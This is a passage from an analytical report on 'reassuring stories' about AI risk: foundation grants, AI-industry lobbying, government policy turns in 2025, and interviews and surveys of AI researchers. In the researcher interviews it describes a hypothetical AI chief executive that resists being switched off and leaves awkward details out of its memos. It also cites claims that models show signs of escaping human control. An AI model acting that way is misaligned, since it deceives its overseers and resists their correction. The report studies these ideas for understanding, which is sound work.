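Under the rule, anyone who used the autocomplete claim to dismiss the risk outright needed much more confidence in the claim, close to certainty. Forecasts about language models didn't deserve that much confidence. In a 2022 tournament that Williams describes, forecasters with excellent records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It happened in July 2025. One miss doesn't discredit them, since some events given a 2.3% chance should happen, but 2.3% was far higher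 than one in 10 million.

### What the foundations paid for

On 1 November 2023, the day Britain's AI Safety Summit opened, ten American foundations announced that they were putting more than $200 million into AI in the public interest. *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances* (Open Society Foundations) lists the funders, including the Ford, MacArthur and Packard foundations, Mozilla and Omidyar Network. Vice President Kamala Harris presented the initiative alongside several government measures. The grants were meant to support equity, democracy and human rights, according to Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*.

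Much of the money probably wasn't new. Open Society Foundations wrote that the ten philanthropies "have $200 million invested" and were building on years of work, and Devex reported that some had already begun making grants. The group also hadn't ruled out work on catastrophic risks. Omidyar Network wrote in its announcement, *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, that it hoped to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms".

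In October 2025, a larger coalition announced a five-year programme covering the arts, work, democracy, education and security (*Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, MacArthur Foundation). At least six of its ten members had also joined the 2023 pledge, so adding the two sums may count some money twice. According to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, "security" ranges from driverless cars to automated loan decisions. The members make many of the grants through their existing programmes. *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* (MacArthur Foundation) describes MacArthur's first contribution.

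Little of the Humanity AI money would otherwise have gone to alignment. Mellon and Doris Duke are known for supporting the arts, Lumina for higher education, and Ford for social justice. They would most likely have made similar grants even if their staff had never heard anyone call a language model autocomplete. Michele Jawando of Omidyar Network defended Humanity AI by saying that "AI is not destiny, it is design". Her argument is about who decides what AI is for, and it applies equally whether or not the models can plan.

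Suppose all the same that one dollar in fifty would have gone to alignment without the claim. That comes to

0.02 × $200m + 0.02 × $500m = $14m,

which is almost certainly too high, given the overlap, and most of the second sum was still unspent in late 2026. Spread over the years from 2023 to 2030, it would be less than $2 million a year. The nine main safety funders gave $541 million in 2025.

Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, these foundations are safety funders, so their grants have not displaced safety funding. Humanity AI also gave $500,000 to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and campaigners together and has published safety guidance for developers of large models.

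Alarm about AI may even have helped raise the money. When the pledge was made in 2023, governments were paying attention to AI largely because of warnings about catastrophe, which gave foundations an unusually good opportunity to urge them to think about discrimination and jobs.

### Would the research have started sooner?

The autocomplete claim is more likely to have reduced the time researchers spent on safety than the money foundations gave, because it gives researchers a direct reason to avoid some safety subjects. If a model contains only statistics about which words go together, there is little point in searching its internals for plans or testing whether it would deceive anyone. GPT-2, a language model that anyone could download and inspect, came out in 2019, so some of this work could have begun several years before it became popular.

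Safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, just after Chomsky's essay and while "stochastic parrot" was a common insult. If the autocomplete claim had been the main obstacle, the growth should have come only after people stopped believing it. ChatGPT seems to have mattered far more than the claim did. The claim also prompted some research. Li and colleagues built their Othello model partly to find out whether language models learn anything beyond surface statistics, and their experiment is now well known in interpretability research.

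If the whole rise had come a year earlier, the conferences would have accepted a little over 200 more safety papers by the end of 2023. A full year is too much delay to attribute to the claim, because early models were weak and researchers generally paid little attention to safety. If the claim accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of such a delay, the conferences accepted about 20 to 50 fewer safety papers because of it. For comparison, they accepted 101 in 2023.

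The autocomplete claim may have had more effect on which topics researchers chose. Papers on scheming, deception or control are still rare. Anyone who thought a model couldn't plan would find those topics the least promising, but research on them also depends heavily on having capable models to study.

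## Who spreads reassuring stories, and have governments acted on them?

Researchers, executives, commentators and officials all tell reassuring stories about AI, and there is little sign that anyone coordinates their messages. AI companies and investors spend heavily on politics, including more than $180 million ahead of the 2026 American elections, but their public arguments are mostly about China, economic growth and conflicting state laws. The American government gave similar reasons when it turned away from "AI safety" in early 2025. Britain also renamed its safety institute that year, and the institute then set up its largest fund for alignment research.

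### How common are they?

Researchers have counted alarming news stories about AI much more carefully than reassuring ones. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to list and categorize the harms each article mentioned. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm, about half covered societal risks such as job losses and election fakery, a third covered legal problems such as privacy and discrimination, and 7.24% covered existential risk. That 7.24% is roughly 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of the collection.

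Another 16,000 or so articles described effects of AI but no harmful ones. Some of them must have been reassuring, but nobody has sorted them, and many were probably about new products. GPT-4o, which sorted the harms, chose a plainly wrong category in about 15% of 1,060 test examples.

Alarm became more common in news coverage of AI after ChatGPT came out. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared the six months before its release with the six months after, using 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the share containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two readers classified 400 sentences that used such language. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and two-thirds of the later ones. The rest were neutral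 or described AI as reducing some other danger.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) provides the best count of optimistic and pessimistic views about AI. It analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, in which scientists, executives and other public figures give long interviews. Language models extracted the guests' conclusions about AI and the reasoning behind each one. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

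Four of the five reassuring stories have a close match among the optimists' arguments.

| Story | Closest arguments on the podcast | Chains of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Far away | There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 |
| Tool AI | The danger is people misusing a tool; people can limit a tool's autonomy | 11 |
| Human in the loop | Oversight, laws and off switches can manage the risk | 4 |
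| Merger | A future of people, machines or hybrids is not a threat | 3 |

These 28 chains equal about a third of the optimistic conclusions. Other optimists argued that AI would lack the drives that evolution gave people, or that it would help humanity survive other threats. The autocomplete claim doesn't appear among their 20 arguments about how fast AI could advance and whether people could control it. The most common pessimistic argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity, had 14 chains.

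Reassurance was neither rare nor dominant on this podcast, but the host chooses his guests, so the proportions may be different in newspapers or parliaments. Koçak and colleagues also found that about two-thirds of the basic disagreements between optimists and pessimists were over forecasts or cause and effect, and only 11% were over values. Honest disagreement would produce this pattern, but the method can't reveal anyone's motives.

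Scholars seldom defend the reassuring side at length. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any papers that make a systematic case against existential risk from AI, because its critics mostly argue in the popular media. Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) collects 35 of the critics' objections and sorts them into six classes:

- priorities (5 objections), such as that superintelligence is too far away or that other problems matter more
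- technical matters (13), such as that AI can be just a tool or that people can always turn it off
- safety research (5), such as that nobody can do useful work on it yet
- ethics (4), such as that a superintelligence would be benevolent
- bias (6), such as that most AI researchers aren't worried
- miscellaneous (2), such as that regulation will prevent any problems.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, treats the objections he lists as errors and doesn't count how often people make them. A longer survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), classifies objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which leaves no place for any that are correct. One objection on the 2021 list, that nobody can make AI safe, is the opposite of reassuring, but it could discourage donors just as much.

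For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in 2020. The academics blamed technology companies, the media and science fiction for a public debate split between threats and miracle cures. The interviews are evidence of what these academics believed, but they don't show who told which story or how often.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined an analysis of 371,312 news articles and 1.39 million tweets with interviews of 57 people who work with AI. They found a recurring debate over whether AI is a passive tool or more like a mind, but didn't measure which view was more common. One interviewee had served on the AI ethics committee of a large international organisation. He said it broke up without agreeing on a standard because its members couldn't find a way to make AI a moral agent. He agreed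 that a machine only does as it is told, but thought the committee could still have settled on some basics. His account suggests that disagreement over whether AI is a tool can delay rule-making even without lobbying.

### Honest doubt and the tobacco strategy

In 2018 Seth Baum, who runs a think tank on global catastrophes, asked whether companies might use doubts about superintelligence as the tobacco industry had used doubts about the link between smoking and cancer. From the 1950s, tobacco companies argued that the science was unsettled, so governments should not regulate cigarettes. Fossil fuel companies later did the same with climate change.

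Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the subject better, from politicised scepticism, which has another aim, such as avoiding regulation. The same sentence can be either, depending on why somebody says it, and one person can have both motives. Classifying a doubt this way therefore doesn't show whether it is correct.

*Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* found some politicised scepticism about superintelligence, but far less than about climate change, according to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, its author's think tank. Some AI researchers seemed to be protecting their field. Inflated promises had led to deep funding cuts in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, so researchers had reason to play down dramatic predictions. Yampolskiy gives the example of a paper on deliberately malevolent AI. Senior researchers contacted its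 authors because they feared its effect on funding for AI research.

Baum saw only hints of the tobacco strategy in companies. Eric Schmidt and Mark Zuckerberg had both dismissed fears of superintelligence, but only two of 45 projects to build general AI had dismissed concern about its risks. He warned that a campaign of doubt could still work very well, because the people who understand AI best often work for the companies that sell it, as if tobacco growers had been the leading experts on cancer. Nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, so doubts about it are hard to resolve. Some of the companies also run the search engines and social networks where people would hear the argument.

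Eight years on, the comparison with tobacco fits badly in one important way. Tobacco executives didn't sign warnings about cancer, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

News coverage of AI also shows little sign of the partisan divide that developed over climate change. In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on AI's harms, slightly more than the 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. Outlets in the United States differed more over which harms to stress than over whether AI was harmful. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that those on the right wrote most about malicious uses of AI, and those on the left about its social and environmental costs.

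### What the companies pay for

AI companies are now spending the kind of political money that Baum thought possible. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying, nearly double what it spent a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that their combined $3.17 million in the second quarter was a record. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes another jump in the third quarter, when tighter regulation was becoming more likely.

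Older technology companies spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any of them, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) adds up the spending of 11 technology companies and their trade associations.

| Who paid | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
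| 11 companies and their trade associations, lobbying | January–March 2026 | $20m |
| Google, lobbying | January–June 2026 | about $6.5m |
| Microsoft, lobbying | January–June 2026 | about $5m |
| Anthropic, lobbying | January–June 2026 | $3.53m |
| OpenAI, lobbying | January–June 2026 | $2.22m |
| Meta, lobbying | July–September 2026 | $5.9m |
| AI companies, executives and investors, election groups | Before the 2026 midterms | over $180m |

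The first row overlaps with others, so the rows can't be added up to a meaningful total. The table also doesn't show how much was spent on reassuring stories about AI, because companies such as Meta and Google also lobby on social media, privacy and competition law. The public filings list subjects and bills, but not the arguments that lobbyists made.

The election money is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts gifts to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't reveal their donors. The best known of these super PACs, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that super PACs with similar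 backers wanted to block state AI rules and punish the politicians who promoted them.

But the $180 million includes money from both sides. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. The total therefore overstates what the industry spent against regulation. It overstates spending on reassurance even more, because opponents of regulation often don't discuss AI risk. For example, a group affiliated with Leading the Future ran an advertisement against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. It attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use.

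When these groups do argue about AI, they usually say that 50 different sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China. Someone who believes superintelligence could kill everyone might still accept that argument. The argument can weaken safety rules without making anyone less worried, so the tobacco strategy poorly describes what the industry has mostly been doing.

### Are companies spreading alarm instead?

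Many people make the opposite charge, that AI executives invented the risk of extinction to make their products sound powerful. Others argue, more carefully, that large companies encourage fear to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025.

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, answered the first version in 2026 with a year-by-year account of her own involvement. In 2009 she stayed for several months with people in California who were worried about AI, and she remembers about twenty of them living nearby. DeepMind was founded the following year and OpenAI in 2015, so the idea can't have begun as an advertisement for those companies. In 2016 she led a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

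Her reply doesn't settle whether executives now find the idea useful. Baum had also thought companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for nature. A company might also say that its rivals' systems are dangerous and its own are safe.

The spending figures only partly support the charge. Anthropic's donation is consistent both with wanting rules for its rivals and with sincere worry. But the rules under discussion would mostly burden the largest developers, and some would let the government stop them from releasing their products, so supporting such rules would be a poor way to market AI. And if fear of AI were simply good for business, Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in many AI companies, would have little reason to oppose the people spreading it.

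### The turn of early 2025

Governments changed their language about AI within a few months. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Three days later, a new order made it US policy to strengthen America's "global AI dominance".

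Governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 to discuss AI safety. Their next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit and gave much more time to investment. President Macron announced €109 billion in planned private spending on AI in France. JD Vance, the American vice president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

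Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute a few days later. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The budgets don't show the retreat that the new names suggest.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: money | £100m promised in 2023 | About £240m in the 2025 spending review, for the next three or four years |
| Britain: main research grants | £8.5m for "systemic safety" (2024) | Over £27m for alignment, partly from outside government |
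| United States: money | Up to $10m (2024) | Up to $10m (2026) |
| United States: main work | Testing models; guidance on safety | Testing models for security risks; assessing foreign models |

The British institute dropped bias and free speech from its work and added a team on criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and images of child abuse. Dropping bias research was a cut under the broad definition of safety research, but under the narrow definition the institute lost no safety research and later gained a good deal.

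Most of that gain comes from the Alignment Project, a fund the institute launched in July 2025. It began with £15 million from the British government and partners including Canada's safety institute, Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced another $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), bringing the total to more than £27 million. Individual grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients may also get computing power. The subjects include game theory, cryptography and the theory of what computers can calculate efficiently, areas where universities may have as much to offer as AI companies.

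OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money, so the total doesn't measure the British government's commitment. Even so, the fund's first £15 million was already more than the institute's main grant programme had offered under the old name. OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects the fund chooses.

The American institute changed more. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that new instructions to its outside partners had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and added the aim of reducing "ideological bias". When the institute got its new name, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But its staff continued to test American companies' models under voluntary agreements, especially to see whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical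 weapons. They also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Biden had asked Congress for about $50 million for the institute in 2025. If a government more worried about AI would have obtained that sum, the shortfall was about $40 million a year. The change of president can explain little of this gap, because Congress hadn't approved the increase before Trump took office.

### Reassurance, China or growth?

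In 2016 the White House said it was setting aside fears of superintelligence because the danger was distant. Officials in early 2025 hardly mentioned how likely or distant the danger was. The Trump administration said Biden's executive order on AI had burdened companies and threatened American leadership. On the day Trump took office, DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and a week later the news cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion.

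Vance gave the clearest evidence that competition mattered in its own right. In a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he said he had read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario in which AI escapes human control. Asked whether the government might need to pause development, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. He didn't dismiss the scenario, but he thought losing the race could be worse.

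Reassurance became more open later in 2025. In August, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users, Sacks wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He argued that the leading models performed about equally well and that none was rapidly improving itself. This is close to the claim that advanced AI is far away. He made the argument seven months after the repeal, so it can't have been the public reason for the repeal, but he may have believed it all along.

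Britain's reasons were different again. Its government refused to sign the Paris declaration partly because it thought the text didn't adequately address AI's threat to national security. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, presented the institute's new name as part of a plan to use AI for economic growth, and said its work wouldn't change.

Poorer countries also put growth first. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African national AI strategies, found that all of them presented AI mainly as a tool for development. Nigeria hoped AI would help build a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wanted to become the continent's AI hub. Where the strategies discussed safety, they focused on near-term risks. A government that urgently needs jobs and public services might spend its money on those even if it believes superintelligence is possible.

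*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) calls people who oppose early regulation "accelerationists". Accelerationists describe AI as a leap for civilisation and warn that rules would hand the advantage to a rival. Their story is in one respect the opposite of a reassuring one, because they expect AI to be enormously powerful soon, but it leads to many of the same policies.

Officials' stated reasons may not be their real ones. Competition with China is a better argument against a pause, which would slow American companies down, than against a $10 million research institute, which would not slow them down and might help them sell more reliable products. An official who cited China as a reason to cut alignment research would therefore also have to believe something else, perhaps that the danger was small. But neither government clearly cut alignment research, so there is little that the influence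 of reassuring stories would help explain.

### The return of alarm in late 2026

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in "The strongest AI bills yet". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for models to be evaluated and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although much of the industry's election spending was meant to get those laws overridden.

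| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies; developers are liable for harm their models do to others by acting in unintended ways; the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

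None of the three proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Still, members of Congress wouldn't propose limits on the growth of AI's abilities if they thought it was only a tool or autocomplete. The evaluations would need staff and methods, so any of the three could increase demand for safety research.

A warning also came from China in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" The essay said that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

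The essay doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, and China is still trying to catch up with American AI, so Vance's doubt about whether China would join a pause remains. But the essay weakens the argument that China would refuse because nobody in the Party takes the danger seriously.

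## What do AI researchers say when asked about safety work?

Many AI researchers give a reason not to worry when someone explains the dangers of advanced AI to them, but most of their reasons for not working on safety are practical. They have other skills, they don't know of a question that fits their research, or they think it is someone else's job. In 97 interviews from early 2022, researchers who rejected the basic worry about alignment were about as willing to work on it as those who accepted it. In a much larger survey in 2023, 70% of researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority. Safety research made up 1.5% of papers at the leading conferences that year.

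Companies and politicians choose their public arguments partly to persuade people. Researchers who answer anonymously have less reason to do so, though they may adjust their answers to be polite to an interviewer or misremember why they chose their field.

### Ninety-seven interviews

*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) draws on video interviews with 97 researchers. Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, conducted the interviews in February and March 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. Ninety-two of the researchers had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the project's website, *Interviews*, describes them as randomly selected. The other five came from personal recommendations.

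Gates emailed people without an introduction, offered to pay them and didn't mention safety in the invitation. By Gates's rough recollection, fewer than 5% of the conference authors agreed, and those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people with time to talk. They were also young, with a median age of 30. Thirty-eight were PhD students and only three were full professors, so they weren't the senior figures who had told the public in 2015 and 2016 that advanced AI was far away.

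Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. After some general questions about AI's benefits and risks, Gates asked when AI might be able to do every human job, then put forward two arguments and asked what the researcher thought of them.

- The alignment argument holds that very intelligent systems won't pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The example was an AI chief executive with instructions to maximise profit, try not to exploit people and avoid running out of money.
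- The argument about instrumental incentives, a form of instrumental convergence, holds that such systems will have reasons to stop people from switching them off or limiting them. The AI chief executive might notice that its plans fail when people object to them, and start leaving the awkward details out of its one-page memos.

Two people then tagged the transcripts so that they could count the answers. The team calls its tagging "somewhat haphazard". One person did most of it, and nobody systematically checked the result. The taggers could also see the rest of each conversation, which may have influenced how they read an ambiguous answer. The interviewer skipped questions when a researcher seemed uninterested or frustrated, so those who answered a given question aren't a random sample of the 97.

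Many researchers also changed their answers as they talked. The team counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it. By that rule, 55 people accepted the alignment argument and 40 didn't, but at least 18 of the 55 had also called it invalid at some point. A stricter rule could have produced a majority against the argument.

### Why they rejected the argument

The objections to the alignment argument included several forms of reassurance:

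- developers will solve the problem in the normal course of building AI
- people will test the systems and add safeguards before releasing them
- nobody will give a powerful system such a badly designed objective
- humans have alignment problems too, and the world survives them
- alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

Fifty-five people also accepted the argument about instrumental incentives, and 36 rejected it. Those who rejected it mostly said that nobody would design an objective with that flaw, or that people or other AI systems would be watching. The second objection is a version of the promise of a human in the loop, and it assumes that whoever is watching will notice what matters.

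The expectation that ordinary development will solve the problem bears on safety funding more directly than most of the five reassuring stories, though it doesn't match any of them. Someone who holds it can agree that alignment is difficult and important, and still think a dedicated research field would duplicate the work of engineers who have to make their products behave as intended. Current practice partly supports this view, since companies now train chatbots on human feedback for commercial reasons. But the technique came out of safety research, so its success also supports having funded that work early. The label also covered a wide mixture of answers, so it shouldn't be read as one settled position.

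Many of the researchers believed advanced AI was far away. Seventy-three of the 97 said at some point that it would arrive eventually. Of those, 32% thought it would take less than 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said longer and 28% gave a very wide range. (Some gave more than one answer.) People who thought it would never arrive most often said they couldn't see how to get there from current progress.

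In one interview transcript, a researcher raised a technical doubt about language models that could turn into reassurance. The researcher thought of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, as a collection of personalities, and wondered how much this would interfere with "its ability to create and execute plans". When the interviewer suggested training it on a single personality, the researcher objected that this would take a "very large amount of text". Earlier, the researcher had called one question "more of a sociological question than it is a technical question", because the problems and methods that count as AI had changed so much in 50 years.

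This is a better argument than the claim that a model only predicts the next word. GPT-3 did shift from one voice to another. But this inconsistency made it less useful, so developers had a commercial reason to fix it, regardless of any concern about safety. A researcher in 2022 could have been right about GPT-3 and still had little reason to be confident that the same would hold for its successors.

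Some objections were judgements about priorities rather than reassurances. Seventeen people thought misuse of AI was a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 thought humanity faced other large risks more dangerous than advanced AI. Someone who held either view might have gone on to work on privacy or pandemics.

### Why they didn't want to work on it

Gates asked researchers whether they would work on alignment, and 55 gave some answer. Thirteen were potentially interested, three were already doing it, 35 said no or were working only on the safety of current systems, and four gave other answers.

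Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who declined said that safety wasn't their problem, that they had other interests and skills, or that they weren't close enough to the forefront of the field to be useful. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems. Many of the researchers also assumed that others, such as governments or the leading companies, were already dealing with the problem or would when necessary.

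Thirteen out of 55 probably overstates researchers' interest in safety work, because the interviewer tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought advanced AI would never come. If nobody else was interested, the true figure was 13 out of 97.

The published percentages can be used to calculate how willingness varied with acceptance of the alignment argument among the 50 people who gave clear answers on both.

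| View of the alignment argument | People | Interested or already working on it | Not interested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted it at some point | 37 | 12 | 25 |
| Never accepted it | 13 | 4 | 9 |

The two groups were almost equally willing, at 32% and 31%. Taken at face value, persuading the sceptics would have recruited nobody. But the 13 sceptics who got the question were probably more open than the 27 who gave no clear answer. Suppose that those 27 had no interest at all, and that accepting the argument would have made all 40 sceptics as willing as the people who did accept it. The number of additional recruits would then be

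40 × 12/37 − 4 ≈ 9.

So the interviews are compatible with anything from no effect to nine more people, on top of the 16 who were interested or already working. Even with nine more, two-thirds of the people who accepted the argument would still have declined.

Views about timing were more closely related to willingness. Interest fell as researchers put advanced AI further into the future, and all three who already worked on alignment expected it within 50 years. Gates concluded that expecting such AI at all was almost a prerequisite for worrying about it. Of the five stories, "far away" is therefore the most likely to have kept these researchers out of safety work. The same skipped questions make the size of the effect hard to judge, though, because the interviewer rarely asked them of people who thought advanced AI was impossible.

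Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Forty-two said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it led them to do something new at work. Eleven of the 13 who had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview replied, and none of them reported doing anything new at work.

That result makes it harder to use stated interest as a measure of future work. Gates suspected that researchers had understood the question to be about whether they were free to take on a new project and whether it was close to their existing work. Some also took "alignment" to mean ethics. The resulting advice was to bring researchers concrete technical problems instead of general philosophical arguments. Capable public models later provided many such problems.

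### Tools and agents

Severin Field based a survey on the interviews, published in 2025 as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field used the language model Claude to extract the objections from 42 of the transcripts, then rewrote the nine leading ones as statements for other experts to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey received 111 replies from academics, engineers, graduate students and safety researchers.

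The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with six of the statements, followed by each group's average score. "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
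| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

The survey had no statement about merging with AI or about autocomplete. The closest match to the autocomplete claim was a written comment in which one expert called language models "non-agential" and said they had no motivations or objectives.

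People who agreed that AIs would be tools also tended to agree that people could switch them off and that the risks were overstated. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool" and contrasts it with "AI as an uncontrollable agent", the view that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The experts don't divide neatly into these two camps. Most of the averages for academics and industry are close to 3, the neutral point, and plenty of people must have held a mixture of the two views.

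At least 19% of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that AGI is too far away to worry about, since 77% agreed with the first statement and 42% with the second, assuming that the same people answered both. The two views can both be true, because AI could cause a catastrophe long before it outperforms the best scientists. Belief in a reassuring story is therefore a poor guide to whether somebody supports safety research. Industry respondents gave the highest average scores to "tools" and "overstated", yet they disagreed most strongly that safety work wastes time.

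The group comparisons rest on very few people. Field emailed 1,090 experts and about 10% replied. The shares reported for each profession are consistent with 86 respondents, including eight safety researchers, and the safety researchers' averages suggest that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey, so their answers reflect one circle and are weak evidence about the whole profession.

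### Does unfamiliarity cause reassurance?

Many of the experts knew little about safety research. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight and 63% for instrumental convergence.

The results section of Field's paper gives 21% as the share of respondents who knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract misreports this as the share who had heard of it. That share was at least 37%, and probably a good deal higher, because the remaining 63% includes people who had heard of the idea but knew nothing more about it.

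Experts who knew AI safety terms were less likely to accept reassuring statements about AI. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those who knew instrumental convergence that well, 29% agreed that AIs will be tools, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

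That may be right, but the correlation can't establish it. A computer-vision researcher who thinks advanced AI is a century away has no reason to read about scalable oversight, so reassurance could cause the unfamiliarity. Where researchers train could also explain both. A student who joins a group of worried researchers will pick up their vocabulary along with their worries, and a student in another laboratory will pick up neither. What people want may matter as well. Experts who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

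Safety researchers account for some of the gap. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them thought people could always turn AIs off. If the 26 included seven safety researchers, none of whom agreed, then about four of the other 19 (21%) did. That is still well below 41%, but one or two different answers would change it noticeably.

The choice of test questions also matters, because the safety terms come from a literature written largely by people who think the danger is real. Researchers who share that view are more likely to have learned the terms, so unfamiliarity with them may not be why other researchers are less worried. The survey also found that the most concerned experts knew slightly less than others about standard machine-learning ideas. A sceptic could therefore attribute their alarm to unfamiliarity with machine learning, using the same reasoning that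 attributes reassurance to unfamiliarity with safety research.

The interviews weaken both versions. Thirty of the 55 researchers who accepted the alignment argument had never heard of AI alignment. Acceptance was only a little more common among those who had heard of it (a little over 60%) than among those who hadn't (a little over half). Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities and have more widely cited papers, so they don't seem to misunderstand their own subject. Gates ran many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so a few of the findings are likely due to chance.

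Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to find a cause. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. These were the Russell extract, the baseline magazine article, Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, and a vivid account of near-future AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Readers found the Russell extract the most convincing. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but no passage had a statistically significant effect.

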